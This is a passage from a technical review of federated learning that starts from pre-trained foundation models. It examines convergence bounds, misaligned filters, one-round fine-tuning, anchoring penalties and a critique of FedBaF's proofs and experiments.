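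Ju and colleagues simulated 3 clients with 50 records each, 200 weights, $\sigma = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and the results closely matched the formula. With those settings and a learning rate of 0.1, $H$ is about 0.82. After 10 rounds, the squared error is 0.191 for a model that started at distance 1 from $w^*$ and 0.048 for one that started exactly at $w^*$. After 30 rounds, the errors are 0.059 and 0.056. The second model's error has grown since the start because noisy and conflicting updates keep pushing it away from the best weights.

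Ju and colleagues conclude that a good starting point saves time but cannot fix the problems caused by differences between clients. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Chen and colleagues, in which pre-training narrowed the gap between federated and pooled training even after the runs had largely converged.

The formula probably leaves out most of what makes uneven data harmful. When each client takes a single step, averaging their models gives the same result as one step on all their data pooled, so there is no client drift. The differences between clients then act as extra sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of records grows. Ju and colleagues also analyse several local steps per round, but their simplified formula for that case assumes the clients don't differ. A linear model also has no features to learn, and under these assumptions it reaches the same solution from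 any starting point, whereas a neural network's solution can depend on where training began.

Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, use a bound that does allow for drift. It covers a single round in which each client takes many steps, and it assumes convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. Let $B$ be the distance from the start to $w^*$, $L$ the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move, and $\zeta^2$ the average squared gradient of the clients' own losses at $w^*$. The error due to differences between clients is then at most proportional to

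$$\left(L\,\zeta^2 B^4\right)^{1/3}$$

The starting point does affect this term, and halving $B$ cuts it by 60 per cent. A nearer start allows a lower learning rate, and clients drift apart less when they take smaller steps. A flatter loss surface also helps, but less. Nguyen and colleagues measured sevenfold lower curvature on CIFAR-10, which would roughly halve this term if it held throughout training.

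Bounds like this one may overstate the harm from uneven data. They use $\zeta^2$, which squares each client's gradient before averaging, so opposite gradients cannot cancel. For example, gradients of −0.30, +0.10 and +0.20 have a mean square of 0.047 even though they sum to zero. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) introduces a measure of what remains after cancelling, the average drift at optimum, and finds it close to zero on several real federated tasks. If that holds generally, uneven data does most of its harm before training reaches the best weights, so a good start would avoid more of it.

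Uneven data across clients still lowers accuracy when training starts from a pre-trained model. In *FedLWS* (2025), FedAvg from a pre-trained ResNet20 reached 91.30 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, but 86.74 per cent with a more uneven 0.1. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 66.77 to 63.98 per cent. Ju and colleagues are therefore right that pre-training does not remove the problem, even if their formula understates how much it helps.

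### Filters that point the wrong way

Neither bound describes how a neural network learns features. *Initialization Matters* (Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that has features but is still small enough to permit a proof. Each of its artificial images has two patches, one with a signal that reveals the class and one with only noise. Each of the network's filters, which are small pattern detectors, adds to the score for one of two classes. A filter multiplies its weights by a patch and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A filter is aligned if, before federated training begins, the signal of its own class gives a result of zero or more. Otherwise it is misaligned and responds to the wrong class.

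To see why this matters, take two equal-sized clinics and a filter that votes "malignant". Reduce the signal to a single number, +1 in malignant pictures and −1 in benign ones, and the filter to a single weight $v$. If the filter outputs zero for a picture, it learns nothing from that picture. If it responds, training raises $v$, either to strengthen a correct response to a malignant picture or to remove a mistaken response to a benign one. Say that each step raises $v$ by 0.2 when all of a clinic's pictures trigger a response, and by 0.1 when half of them do. After ten local steps and one averaging, $v$ is:

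| Start | Both clinics have both kinds of picture | One clinic has only malignant pictures, the other only benign |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, $v = 0.05$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Misaligned, $v = -0.05$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The aligned filter learns from malignant pictures at every step, and the average is the same whichever clinic has them. The misaligned filter initially responds only to benign pictures. In the benign-only clinic, the first step raises it to 0.15. It then correctly ignores every picture there, so it stops learning. In the malignant-only clinic, it never responds, so it stays at −0.05 however long the clinic trains. When both clinics have both kinds, the benign pictures reverse the filter's sign in the first step, and the malignant ones improve it over the other nine.

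Jhunjhunwala and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $s$ be the number of local steps per round and $h$ the share of all records that belong to their client's smaller class, which runs from 0 when each client has one class to ½ when every client has equal numbers of both. Early in training, an aligned filter learns the signal at a rate of at least $s$ per round, up to a constant, and a misaligned one at a rate of at least $1 + h(s-1)$. Meanwhile every filter memorises noise from the training images at a rate proportional to $s$, however the data are divided. The guaranteed ratio of signal to noise in a misaligned filter is therefore

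$$h + \frac{1-h}{s}$$

times that in an aligned one. With 100 local steps, this factor is about 0.5 if the clients' data are balanced and 0.01 if each client has a single class.

The misaligned filter in the example has reversed direction by the end of the round, so it could still catch up. But clients that take many local steps can fit their training data within a few rounds, partly by memorising noise, and the network learns more slowly after that. A bad start can therefore lower final accuracy as well as slow training.

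This also explains why pre-training helps federated training more than pooled training. Pooled training corresponds to $s = 1$, where the factor is 1 and misaligned filters carry no extra penalty. When Jhunjhunwala and colleagues trained SqueezeNet on CIFAR-10, ImageNet weights added 13.7 points of accuracy with non-IID clients, 4.1 with nearly IID clients and 2.1 with pooled data.

Pre-training helps because, if it goes on long enough, it aligns every filter with the signal in the pre-training data. If the federated task has a similar signal, the filters are already aligned with it when federated training starts. A mismatch between the two signals could explain why ImageNet weights barely helped on one set of chest X-rays.

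### Testing the filter explanation

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues first tested the theory on 20 artificial records, with two clients and ten filters per class. Test error rose with the number of misaligned filters, and much faster when each client had a single class. With half the filters misaligned, error also rose with the number of local steps and with how unevenly the data was split between the clients, but neither had any effect when every filter was aligned.

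Real images have no known signal, so the researchers instead judged a filter's alignment by comparing the sign of its output at the start and end of training. They called the filter misaligned if the sign changed for most inputs. In these tests, 20 clients trained a ResNet-18 starting from either ImageNet-pre-trained or random weights.

| Dataset (Dirichlet parameter) | Misaligned filters, pre-trained start | Misaligned filters, random start |
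|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (0.05) | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.3) | 12.6% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (0.3) | 15.0% | 35.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of misaligned filters hardly depended on how unevenly the data were divided among clients, but pre-training raised accuracy more when the division was more uneven. This matches the theory's prediction that the starting weights determine which filters are misaligned and the data determine how much those filters reduce accuracy.

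The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was 0.001 for the pre-trained runs and 0.01 for the randomly initialized ones. A lower learning rate makes the weights move more slowly, and a network whose weights move less will have fewer sign changes whatever the reason.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to the theory, training a two-layer network to tell aeroplanes from cars with 20 clients and very uneven data. After pre-training on albatrosses and racing cars, 3.1 per cent of the filters were misaligned, compared with 25.7 per cent when training started from random weights, and accuracy was higher. Pre-training on the aeroplanes and cars themselves left no filters misaligned and gave the best accuracy. The proof covers only two classes and a two-layer network whose final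 layer is fixed. The researchers suggest how to extend the idea to transformers, the networks behind most current language models, but they have not proved or tested it there.

### Damage that builds up through the layers

In a deep network, each layer works on the output of the previous layer, so small errors in early layers can grow. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by comparing each layer's features just before and just after the server averaged the clients' models. In one test, the clients held pictures of the same kinds of object in different styles, such as clip art and quick drawings.

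A trained network normally groups images of the same class together and keeps different classes apart, more strongly in deeper layers. Averaging clients' weights partly undid this. Images of the same class became more scattered and classes moved closer together, and the effect grew with depth. Yet averaging changed the weights themselves less in deeper layers, except in the final one. The distance between clients' weights is therefore a poor guide to the harm, since small changes in early layers can add up to large changes in the features. The final layer also fitted the altered features less well.

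Averaging the clients' models disturbed the features less when a ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its early layers already extract useful features, so fewer errors build up in the later layers. A pre-trained start also keeps the clients' models more alike, especially when the data are very uneven. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* found this by comparing how ten clients' models represent the same images after local training.

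Chen and colleagues tested on data shared by all clients and found that averaging helps. Zhu and colleagues measured the damage from averaging using each client's own data, but when they tested the features on other clients' images, the averaged model did better than the separate ones.

Differences between clients can be useful. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (2022) studies clients that need the same underlying features but combine them in different ways. It proves that FedAvg learns those features faster when the clients' needs are more varied, if they take at least two local steps per round. Taking one step per round cannot guarantee success, even from a strong start. In this study, the clients' different goals reveal which features they share, whereas in the clinics example one clinic lacks the pictures that a filter needs. Both results can hold, so how much damage pre-training can prevent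 depends on how the clients differ.

### One round instead of many

The third explanation concerns how little fine-tuning changes a foundation model. If the weights barely move, each client's gradients stay much the same throughout training, and it should hardly matter whether the server averages the models once or many times. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, compare the two procedures with the same total number of local steps. They bound the difference $\varepsilon$ between the resulting updates by

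$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le L\,\tau\,T\,k\,m\,\lVert w_0\rVert$$

- $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move.
- $\tau$ limits how far the weights move from the start, as a fraction of $\lVert w_0\rVert$. It has nothing to do with FedBaF's $\tau_t$, which is part of the anchor strength.
- $T$ is the number of rounds in the many-round version, and $k$ is the number of local steps in each.
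- $m$ is the number of clients.
- $\lVert w_0\rVert$ is the length of the starting weights, taken as one long vector.

In the one-round version, a client keeps training from its own weights instead of restarting from the average. The two positions differ by roughly $\tau\lVert w_0\rVert$ at most, so the gradients differ by about $L\tau\lVert w_0\rVert$ at most. Summing this over $Tk$ steps and $m$ clients gives the bound. The bound omits the learning rates and sums the clients' differences even though the server averages them, so it is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for calculating a number.

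Wang and colleagues measured much lower values of $L$ and $\tau$ in foundation models than in small ones, while $\lVert w_0\rVert$ showed no clear trend with size. One round was clearly worse than several for a ResNet-18 and a small text model, but about as good for larger language models. However, the ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 50 rounds, while the language models with a billion parameters or more trained for only three, which are much easier to match with one round.

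On some of the tests, training also barely changed the scores, so the number of rounds couldn't make much difference either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-13b scored 46.2 per cent without fine-tuning. LoRA training on MMLU questions raised that to 47.2 per cent with three rounds and 48.4 per cent with one. TinyLlama stayed at about 25 per cent either way, which is what guessing would give.

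The hardest test gave exam questions to ten clients and general instructions to ten others. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers in a conversation test, with these average scores:

| Model | Parameters | No fine-tuning | LoRA: three rounds / one | Full fine-tuning: three rounds / one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 3.47 | 3.65 / 3.74 | 2.97 / 2.38 |
| Gemma-2b | 2 billion | 3.60 | 3.46 / 3.66 | 2.75 / 2.50 |
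| Llama-7b | 7 billion | 2.86 | 2.99 / 3.54 | 2.31 / 2.21 |
| Llama-13b | 13 billion | 2.69 | 2.86 / 3.26 | 3.05 / 2.62 |

At every model size, one round beat three with LoRA but lost to three with full fine-tuning. This fits the theory, because full fine-tuning moves the weights further. The effect of model size is less clear. Averaged over this and two easier divisions of the data, the advantage of one round with LoRA grew steadily from −0.05 for TinyLlama to 0.81 for Llama-13b, but full fine-tuning showed no such trend. Three rounds of LoRA left Llama-13b with an average of 2.71, barely above its score without training, so the three-round version may just have been badly tuned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learning-rate schedule played a part.

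If the result holds, it would greatly reduce data transfer. By one estimate, fully fine-tuning Llama-13b with ten clients means moving about 3,000 gigabytes over three rounds but 1,000 over one.

### Later tests of the one-round result

Newer experiments suggest that one round often gives most of the gain. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medical image model with data from the United States, Vietnam and Spain. The average AUROC was 68.7 without fine-tuning, 78.1 when the server merged the clients' models once, and 80.2 after five rounds. One merge gave about four-fifths of the improvement, though it barely beat the best model trained by a single client, which scored 77.6. More rounds helped on all four datasets, but each result comes from a single run.

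The result of the single merge also depended on how the server averaged the clients' updates. Averaging LoRA's two factors separately gave 68.4, no better than leaving the model unchanged. To reach 78.1, the server had to multiply each client's factors together before averaging, then compress the result. An operator who saw the low score from a faulty merge could easily conclude, wrongly, that one round is not enough.

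*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports a similar levelling off. The average AUROC over three sites rose from 76.7 with one round to 77.9 with five, then to 78.1 with either 10 or 50. This experiment varied the number of rounds but not the starting weights, so it can't show whether pre-training was responsible.

Stopping after one round can also give a worse result than not collaborating. According to *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), which fine-tunes language models on medical data, the first merged model may do worse than the best client's own LoRA model because the clients' updates point in different directions. Later rounds correct this. Tao and colleagues found a related problem in model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned copies of a model. They showed that task arithmetic, a common merging method, is mathematically the same as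 one round of FedAvg. Techniques for handling differences between clients often produced a better merged model than plain averaging, even with Llama 2.

The clearest counterexample comes from robot control. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fine-tunes pre-trained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Even π0.5, with 3.2 billion parameters, needed about 100 rounds before LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning. LoRA ran about 20 rounds behind for π0.5, 40 to 60 behind for GR00T N1.7 and roughly 100 behind for SmolVLA. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are almost the same size, and the study links the lag to the strength of pre-training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, LoRA had suited one-round training. A method that changes the weights only slightly makes the timing of the averaging less important,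 but it may take much longer to learn a task that demands large changes.

Model size may still help by itself. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) proves that differences between clients' data slow training less as a network gets wider, and not at all in the limit of infinite width. But larger foundation models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Zhu and colleagues found that the damage from averaging builds up with depth.

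### What the explanations predict

All three explanations predict that pre-training will help most when the foundation model's data resemble the clients' data. The filter explanation and Tao and colleagues' bound also predict a greater benefit when clients differ more, and the filter explanation predicts a greater benefit when clients train longer between rounds. Most of the experiments on images agree with these predictions.

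The two explanations differ on whether the advantage of a pre-trained start lasts. In Ju and colleagues' formula, it always fades, and a random start eventually does just as well. If misaligned filters are the problem, the network may fit its training data before those filters recover, in which case the advantage is permanent. Chen and colleagues' runs, which had levelled off, support the second explanation for image networks, but they don't rule out a very slow recovery.

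They also differ on whether the model should stay near its starting weights. Wang and colleagues' bound favours a model that does, but a filter that points the wrong way has to move before it can learn. An operator who uses the foundation model as an anchor, pulling the trained model back towards it in every round, could preserve good features and limit the drift caused by uneven data. But if the foundation model suits the task badly, the same pull would keep undoing the clients' corrections to its filters.

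## Pulling the model back toward the pre-trained weights during training

An anchor lets the foundation model influence training after the first round. Whether that helps depends on which point the model is pulled toward, how strong the pull is and whether it weakens over time. Several federated methods have similar formulas because they all penalise a squared distance, but many of them measure that distance from something other than $w_{pre}$.

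### A penalty toward the foundation model

Ordinary training often includes weight decay, a small penalty that pulls every weight toward zero. Zero is an odd target for a model that began with useful weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, replaced it with the pre-trained values. Their method, L2-SP (for "starting point"), minimises

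$$F(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_S - w_{pre}\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w_N\rVert^2$$

Here $w_S$ stands for the weights the model shares with the foundation model, and $w_N$ for the weights in new layers, such as a replaced final layer. The new layers have no pre-trained values to return to, so they get ordinary weight decay.

The experiments used pooled data rather than federated clients. L2-SP raised accuracy from 79.6 to 84.2 per cent on indoor scenes and from 81.4 to 85.1 per cent on dog breeds. On Caltech 256, a dataset of everyday objects, it added 2.0 points with 30 training images per class and 1.1 points with 60. The penalty therefore seems to help most when data are scarce, as they often are at a single client. It also preserved more of the foundation model's original abilities. After fine-tuning on dog breeds, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 4.7 points with L2-SP, compared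 with 14.1 points with ordinary weight decay.

A quadratic approximation shows where such a penalty leaves the model. Take one direction in weight space and let $\kappa$ be the curvature of the loss in that direction, meaning how quickly the error rises as the weights move away from $w^*$. The best penalised weights are then

$$\frac{\kappa\, w^* + \lambda\, w_{pre}}{\kappa + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a tenth of the gap between $w^*$ and $w_{pre}$ remains when $\kappa = 9$, and nine tenths remains when $\kappa = 1/9$. The penalty has little effect where the data strongly constrain the weights, and otherwise keeps the model close to the foundation model.

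Pulling the model back toward the pre-trained weights, as L2-SP does, helps only if the foundation model is roughly right wherever the data are weak. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine found that L2-SP helped even when the pre-training data were not very similar to the task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) tested datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet, and L2-SP did worse than weight decay on them. Applying L2-SP to some layers and ordinary weight decay to the upper ones, which have to specialise most, usually worked better.

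*AugFL* (2025) uses the same squared distance in federated training. It bounds the "forgetting cost", which is the final model's loss on the original pre-training task, and shows that a suitable $\lambda$ lets the model learn the clients' task while still performing well on the pre-training task. An operator who only wants a skin-lesion classifier may not care about the pre-training task.

### References that move with the model

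FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, has each client minimise

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

FedProx measures distance from $w_t$ instead of $w_{pre}$, so it slows each client down without holding the model near a fixed point. Suppose there is only one client, and it fully minimises the FedProx objective in every round. Each round multiplies its distance from $w^*$ by $\mu/(\kappa+\mu)$, so with $\mu = \kappa$ the distance halves every round and approaches zero. L2-SP with $\lambda = \kappa$ also halves the initial distance, but the model then gets no closer.

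FedProx also lets slow devices return unfinished work. On very uneven data, it raised test accuracy by an average of 22 points over a version of FedAvg that dropped those devices. This gain is not evidence that anchoring to a foundation model helps, and FedProx lost most of its advantage in Nguyen and colleagues' tests when training started from pre-trained weights.

The reference can also be an average of several past models. In FedRef, which Yoon, De Neve and Choi (2025), in *Effective Unbounded Drift Control in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, propose, the server computes

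$$w_{ref} = \sum_{i=1}^{\rho} \frac{\rho - i + 1}{\rho(\rho+1)/2}\; w_{t+1-i}$$

With $\rho = 4$, the last four shared models get 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the weight. The server then takes one gradient step on the penalty $\lambda\lVert w - w_{ref}\rVert^2$. With a step size of $s$, that amounts to a small blend:

$$w \;\rightarrow\; (1 - 2s\lambda)\,w + 2s\lambda\, w_{ref}$$

The method pulls the model back toward the pre-trained weights only when the clients' loss changes by more than a set threshold, so most of the time it can run as plain FedAvg.

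FedRef's measured gains over FedAvg are tiny. Yoon and colleagues trained ten clients on FEMNIST with randomly mismatched learning rates, and sometimes replaced a client's update with an old shared model. When the probability of such a disturbance was 0.2, FedRef scored 65.38 per cent and FedAvg 65.32. At 0.6, they scored 28.72 and 28.43. The FedRef figures are the best of nine combinations of settings, and at 0.6 the other eight all scored below FedAvg. The results at 0.4 look a little better for FedRef, since seven of the nine combinations beat FedAvg. A reference built from past rounds can smooth out a bad round, but it contains only what the model has already learned from the clients.

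### Freezing as an unlimited pull

Freezing a weight is what happens to L2-SP as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. The weight cannot drift, but it cannot improve either. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FedFrozen*, analyse this trade-off for attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position in the input draw on other positions. In a simplified version, the output is

$$\phi(HW^Q)\,\phi(HW^K)^{\top} H W^V$$

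where $H$ is the input and $\phi$ is a fixed function with positive values. The query and key weights, $W^Q$ and $W^K$, determine which positions matter to each other. The value weights, $W^V$, determine what passes between them.

FedFrozen trains everything for a few warm-up rounds, then freezes the query and key weights and trains only the value weights. The price is what Du and colleagues call freezing bias:

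$$\min_{W^V} f(W^Q_{frozen}, W^K_{frozen}, W^V) \;-\; \min_{W^Q,\,W^K,\,W^V} f(W^Q, W^K, W^V)$$

This is the loss that would remain even with perfect value weights. More warm-up can reduce it, but the bound also contains an error from differences between clients, which grows with every warm-up round. The query and key weights are still poor if they are frozen too early, but freezing them late allows more drift. Once they are frozen, the remaining problem is much easier, and the guarantee for this stage no longer requires a limit on how much the clients differ. The proof covers only simplified attention, though the algorithm also runs on standard transformers.

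FedFrozen freezes weights that the clients have already adjusted. Methods more commonly freeze the foundation model from the start and train an add-on, and the choice of add-on matters a good deal. Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, did this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. On an uneven split of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.42 per cent when the clients learned only a text prompt and 96.80 per cent when they trained small modules inside the network.

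Freezing the pre-trained weights $w_{pre}$ does not by itself keep the model's behaviour fixed. Singha and colleagues trained prompts on CIFAR-100 and left every weight in the original model unchanged. Calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 1.93 points with pooled data and 9.27 with federated clients. Accuracy fell from 77.86 to 72.43 per cent.

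### Why a constant pull never lets go

Suppose the server does the pulling, with a constant anchor strength $a$, and honest training closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap to $w^*$ each round ($\eta$ is not the learning rate here). Then

$$w'_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = \frac{w'_{t+1} + a\,w_{pre}}{1+a}$$

The model settles where a round leaves it unchanged. Setting $w_{t+1} = w_t = w$ and rearranging gives

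$$w = \frac{\eta\, w^* + a\, w_{pre}}{\eta + a}$$

A fraction $a/(\eta + a)$ of the gap between $w_{pre}$ and $w^*$ remains. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$, that fraction is one sixth, no matter how many rounds follow.

For example, suppose one of the clinics' weights is 0.40 in the foundation model and its best value is 0.70. In the shared model, the weight settles at 0.65. Each round, the clinics raise it to 0.675 and the server pulls it back to 0.65. The clinics keep training and communicating as much as before, but the model has stopped improving.

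A pull of strength 0.1 may be mild early in training, while the clients are learning quickly, but it can dominate later, when progress usually slows and they are making fine adjustments. If the clients close a tenth of the gap per round, this strength leaves half of the gap. If they close only a hundredth, it leaves ten elevenths.

So the pull has to fade, and fast enough compared with the clients' progress, unless $w_{pre}$ is already as good as $w^*$. If its strength starts at 1 and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, it is still about 0.07 after 200 rounds. With $\eta = 0.5$, roughly 12 per cent of the gap then remains.

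### FedBaF, line by line

FedBaF, by Park and colleagues, makes the pull fade in two ways at once. Training starts from random weights. Each round first runs ordinary FedAvg to get the clients' average $w'_{t+1}$, then adds three steps.

First, the server measures how much the clients changed the model:

$$\tau_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t+1}}\left\lVert \frac{w'_{t+1}}{\lVert w'_{t+1}\rVert} - \frac{w_t}{\lVert w_t\rVert} \right\rVert$$

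Because each set of weights is divided by its length, only a change of direction counts. The norm of the difference between the two sets cannot exceed 2. If the model had just two weights and moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the norm would be 0.63.

Next, the server draws a random number $u_t$ between 1 and 2 and sets $\alpha_t = \psi u_t/\tau_0$, where $\psi$ is a constant the operator chooses. Dividing by $\tau_0$, the value from the first round, puts different kinds of networks on the same scale. The draw is random to make it harder for clients to work out $w_{pre}$.

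Finally, the server blends $w_{pre}$ into the average as in the constant-pull example, but with anchor strength $a_t = \alpha_t\tau_t$ in place of $a$. If $d_t$ is the norm in the formula for $\tau_t$, the strength works out as

$$a_t = \psi\, u_t\, \frac{d_t}{d_0}\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{t+1}}$$

Park and colleagues recommend a first-round strength between 1 and 2, which corresponds to $\psi = 1$. If the change per round has fallen to a tenth of its first-round value by the hundredth round, the strength in that round is between 0.01 and 0.02.

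The factor $d_t/d_0$ has more effect than it might appear to. In a simplified example that is not in the paper, a single weight has $w^* = 0$, $w_{pre} = 1$ and a random start at 2. Clients close half the gap each round, and $u_t$ is always 1.5. The example uses plain distance for $d_t$ because direction means little for a single number.

| Anchor strength | Weight after ten rounds (best value 0) |
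|---|---|
| None | 0.002 |
| Constant at 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5, fading as $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ | 0.49 |
| FedBaF's rule | 0.06 |

With the square root alone, the model is still nearly halfway from the best value to the foundation model. FedBaF's rule brings it most of the way to the best value, because the pull weakens as the clients' changes shrink. The example understates the benefit of anchors, because its clients have no noise or disagreement for an anchor to correct. In real training, noise and disagreement keep $d_t$ from reaching zero, and the square root weakens the pull further. In Park and colleagues' runs without attackers, $d_t$ fell toward zero after several rounds.

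Foundation models rarely have the same layers as the shared model. If only the first or last layer differs, FedBaF leaves that layer out of the blend and trains it from random weights. If the foundation model is deeper, the server matches sections of the two networks, favouring those near the input, and uses only the layers that fit. If its layers are wider, the server takes parameters from the start of each layer until it has as many as the shared model needs. This last rule seems the least reliable, because the units in a layer work together and their order is usually arbitrary. The convergence analysis assumes that the two networks have the same architecture, so it doesn't cover these cases.

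McMahan and colleagues found that averaging networks from different random starts gives a bad model, so it is puzzling that FedBaF can mix a barely trained random network with a foundation model in its first round. This probably works because the clients go on training from the blend. A first-round strength between 1 and 2 makes the new model half to two-thirds foundation model. If $u_t$ were 1.5 and the clients' changes stayed as large as in the first round, only about 6 per cent of the random starting weights would remain after four rounds. FedBaF may then amount to weight initialisation spread over several rounds, followed by a weakening anchor. That would explain why its results are so close to those of weight initialisation, but it also raises the question of how well the foundation model stays hidden.

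### What the proofs establish

Park and colleagues offer two propositions and a convergence bound to explain why FedBaF should train faster than FedAvg, but none of the three quite explains it.

Proposition 2 concerns early rounds with uneven data. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance from $w^*$ to the farthest client model and $\gamma$ the distance from $w^*$ to $w_{pre}$. Then

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\delta_t + a_t\gamma}{1 + a_t}$$

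The right-hand side is smaller than $\delta_t$ if $\gamma < \delta_t$. The inequality is correct, but the proposition assumes that the foundation model is closer to the best weights than the client models are, and an operator would mainly want to know whether that is true.

It also lowers a ceiling on the error, not necessarily the error itself. Suppose $w^* = 0$, two equally weighted clients finish at +1 and −1, $w_{pre} = 0.4$ and $a_t = 1$. Blending lowers the ceiling from 1 to 0.7. But the clients' errors cancel, so the plain average is exactly 0, and blending moves it to 0.2. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* found this kind of cancelling on several real federated tasks.

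Proposition 1 is more ambitious. It covers rounds in which the foundation model is farther from $w^*$ than the clients' average is, and says that blending still brings the model closer as long as the pull is weak enough. With $b = \lVert w'_{t+1} - w^*\rVert$, the condition is

$$a_t < \frac{2b^2}{\gamma^2 - b^2}$$

The proof has a gap. The exact squared distance after blending is

$$\frac{b^2 + a_t^2\gamma^2 + 2a_t\,(w'_{t+1} - w^*)\cdot(w_{pre} - w^*)}{(1+a_t)^2}$$

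and the proof leaves out the last term of the numerator. That is legitimate only when the term is zero or negative. A counterexample, again not from the paper, takes one line. Let $w^* = 0$, $w'_{t+1} = 1$, $w_{pre} = 2$ and $a_t = 0.5$. The condition holds, since 0.5 is less than 2/3. The blend is $(1 + 0.5 \times 2)/1.5 = 1.33$, which is farther from $w^*$ than the 1 it started from. Without the missing term, the formula would have given 0.94.

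Part of the argument holds if the two errors are unrelated, because they will then be nearly at right angles in a space of millions of weights, and the missing term will be close to zero. Blending them works like averaging two independent measurements, where even the worse one helps a little. With $b = 1$, $\gamma = 2$ and a strength of 0.25, the distance falls from 1 to 0.89. But after the first blend, the shared model carries part of the foundation model's error, which makes the missing term positive unless local training removes that part. In the constant-pull example, the shared model's whole remaining error came from $w_{pre}$.

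The convergence bound limits the average squared gradient of the loss, which should shrink as training approaches a minimum. The anchor tightens the bound if it pulls the model in a direction that reduces the loss, which Park and colleagues assume it does. The bound also includes a term for local training. In the published version this term shrinks with the learning rate, but that seems to come from a division error. When the division is done consistently and every client takes the same number of steps, the term is at least $4\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest gradient that the analysis allows. The squared gradient can't exceed $\beta^2$ anyway, so the bound doesn't show whether training converges.

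All three arguments also treat $w^*$ as one fixed point. A neural network has many equally good sets of weights. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. FedAvg may therefore reach a solution far from $w_{pre}$ when it starts from random weights, even if another good solution is close to $w_{pre}$. FedBaF may work by steering training toward that nearer solution. A theory of this effect would have to compare different solutions rather than distances to one of them.

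### Results without attackers

The case for FedBaF therefore rests on experiments. Park and colleagues compared it with a random start and with weight initialisation. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 clients, ten active in each round, and gave each client only two classes in the non-IID runs. The table shows results with FedAvg as the underlying method and no malicious clients. The first eight rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower perplexity is better.

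| Task and foundation model | Client data | Random start | Weight initialisation | FedBaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet from 100,000 Tiny-ImageNet images | IID | 82.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| | non-IID | 57.3 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10, official ImageNet Vision Transformer | IID | 47.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| | non-IID | 41.3 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Weather photographs, Vision Transformer from 2,500 images | IID | 74 | 82 | 82 |
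| | non-IID | 64 | 76 | 88 |
| Weather photographs, Vision Transformer from 5,000 images | IID | 74 | 72 | 72 |
| | non-IID | 64 | 78 | 76 |
| Next word, Transformer from 640,000 samples | – | 536.5 | 172.8 | 128.6 |
| Next word, Transformer from 1,280,000 samples | – | 536.5 | 202.6 | 183.3 |

On CIFAR-10, FedBaF beats a random start. With non-IID clients, it gains 16 points with the ResNet and 30 with the Vision Transformer, a transformer that processes images as sequences of small patches. It also takes much less computation. To reach 50 per cent accuracy with the ResNet, the clients did 2.63 trillion basic operations from a random start, 0.21 trillion with weight initialisation and 0.20 trillion with FedBaF. FedBaF therefore appears to give operators nearly all the benefit of a foundation model even when they can't send the model out.

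FedBaF's advantage over weight initialisation is much less certain. Each score is the best of three trials, and Park and colleagues give no measure of how much the trials varied. Taking the best score also favours methods whose results vary more. If two methods had the same average score, but one had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and the other 1 point, the best of three would put the more variable method about 0.8 points ahead on average. Most of the CIFAR-10 differences are about that size.

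The differences on non-IID data are at least consistent in direction. Park and colleagues also ran CIFAR-10 with FedProx and FedAdam as the underlying method and with a ResNet pre-trained on fewer images. FedBaF scored 0.7 to 2.5 points higher in all eight non-IID comparisons without attackers, and level or slightly lower on IID data. One would expect this pattern if the anchor were countering client drift, but several of the runs are nearly identical. For instance, FedProx's penalty was so weak that its ResNet scores barely differ from FedAvg's.

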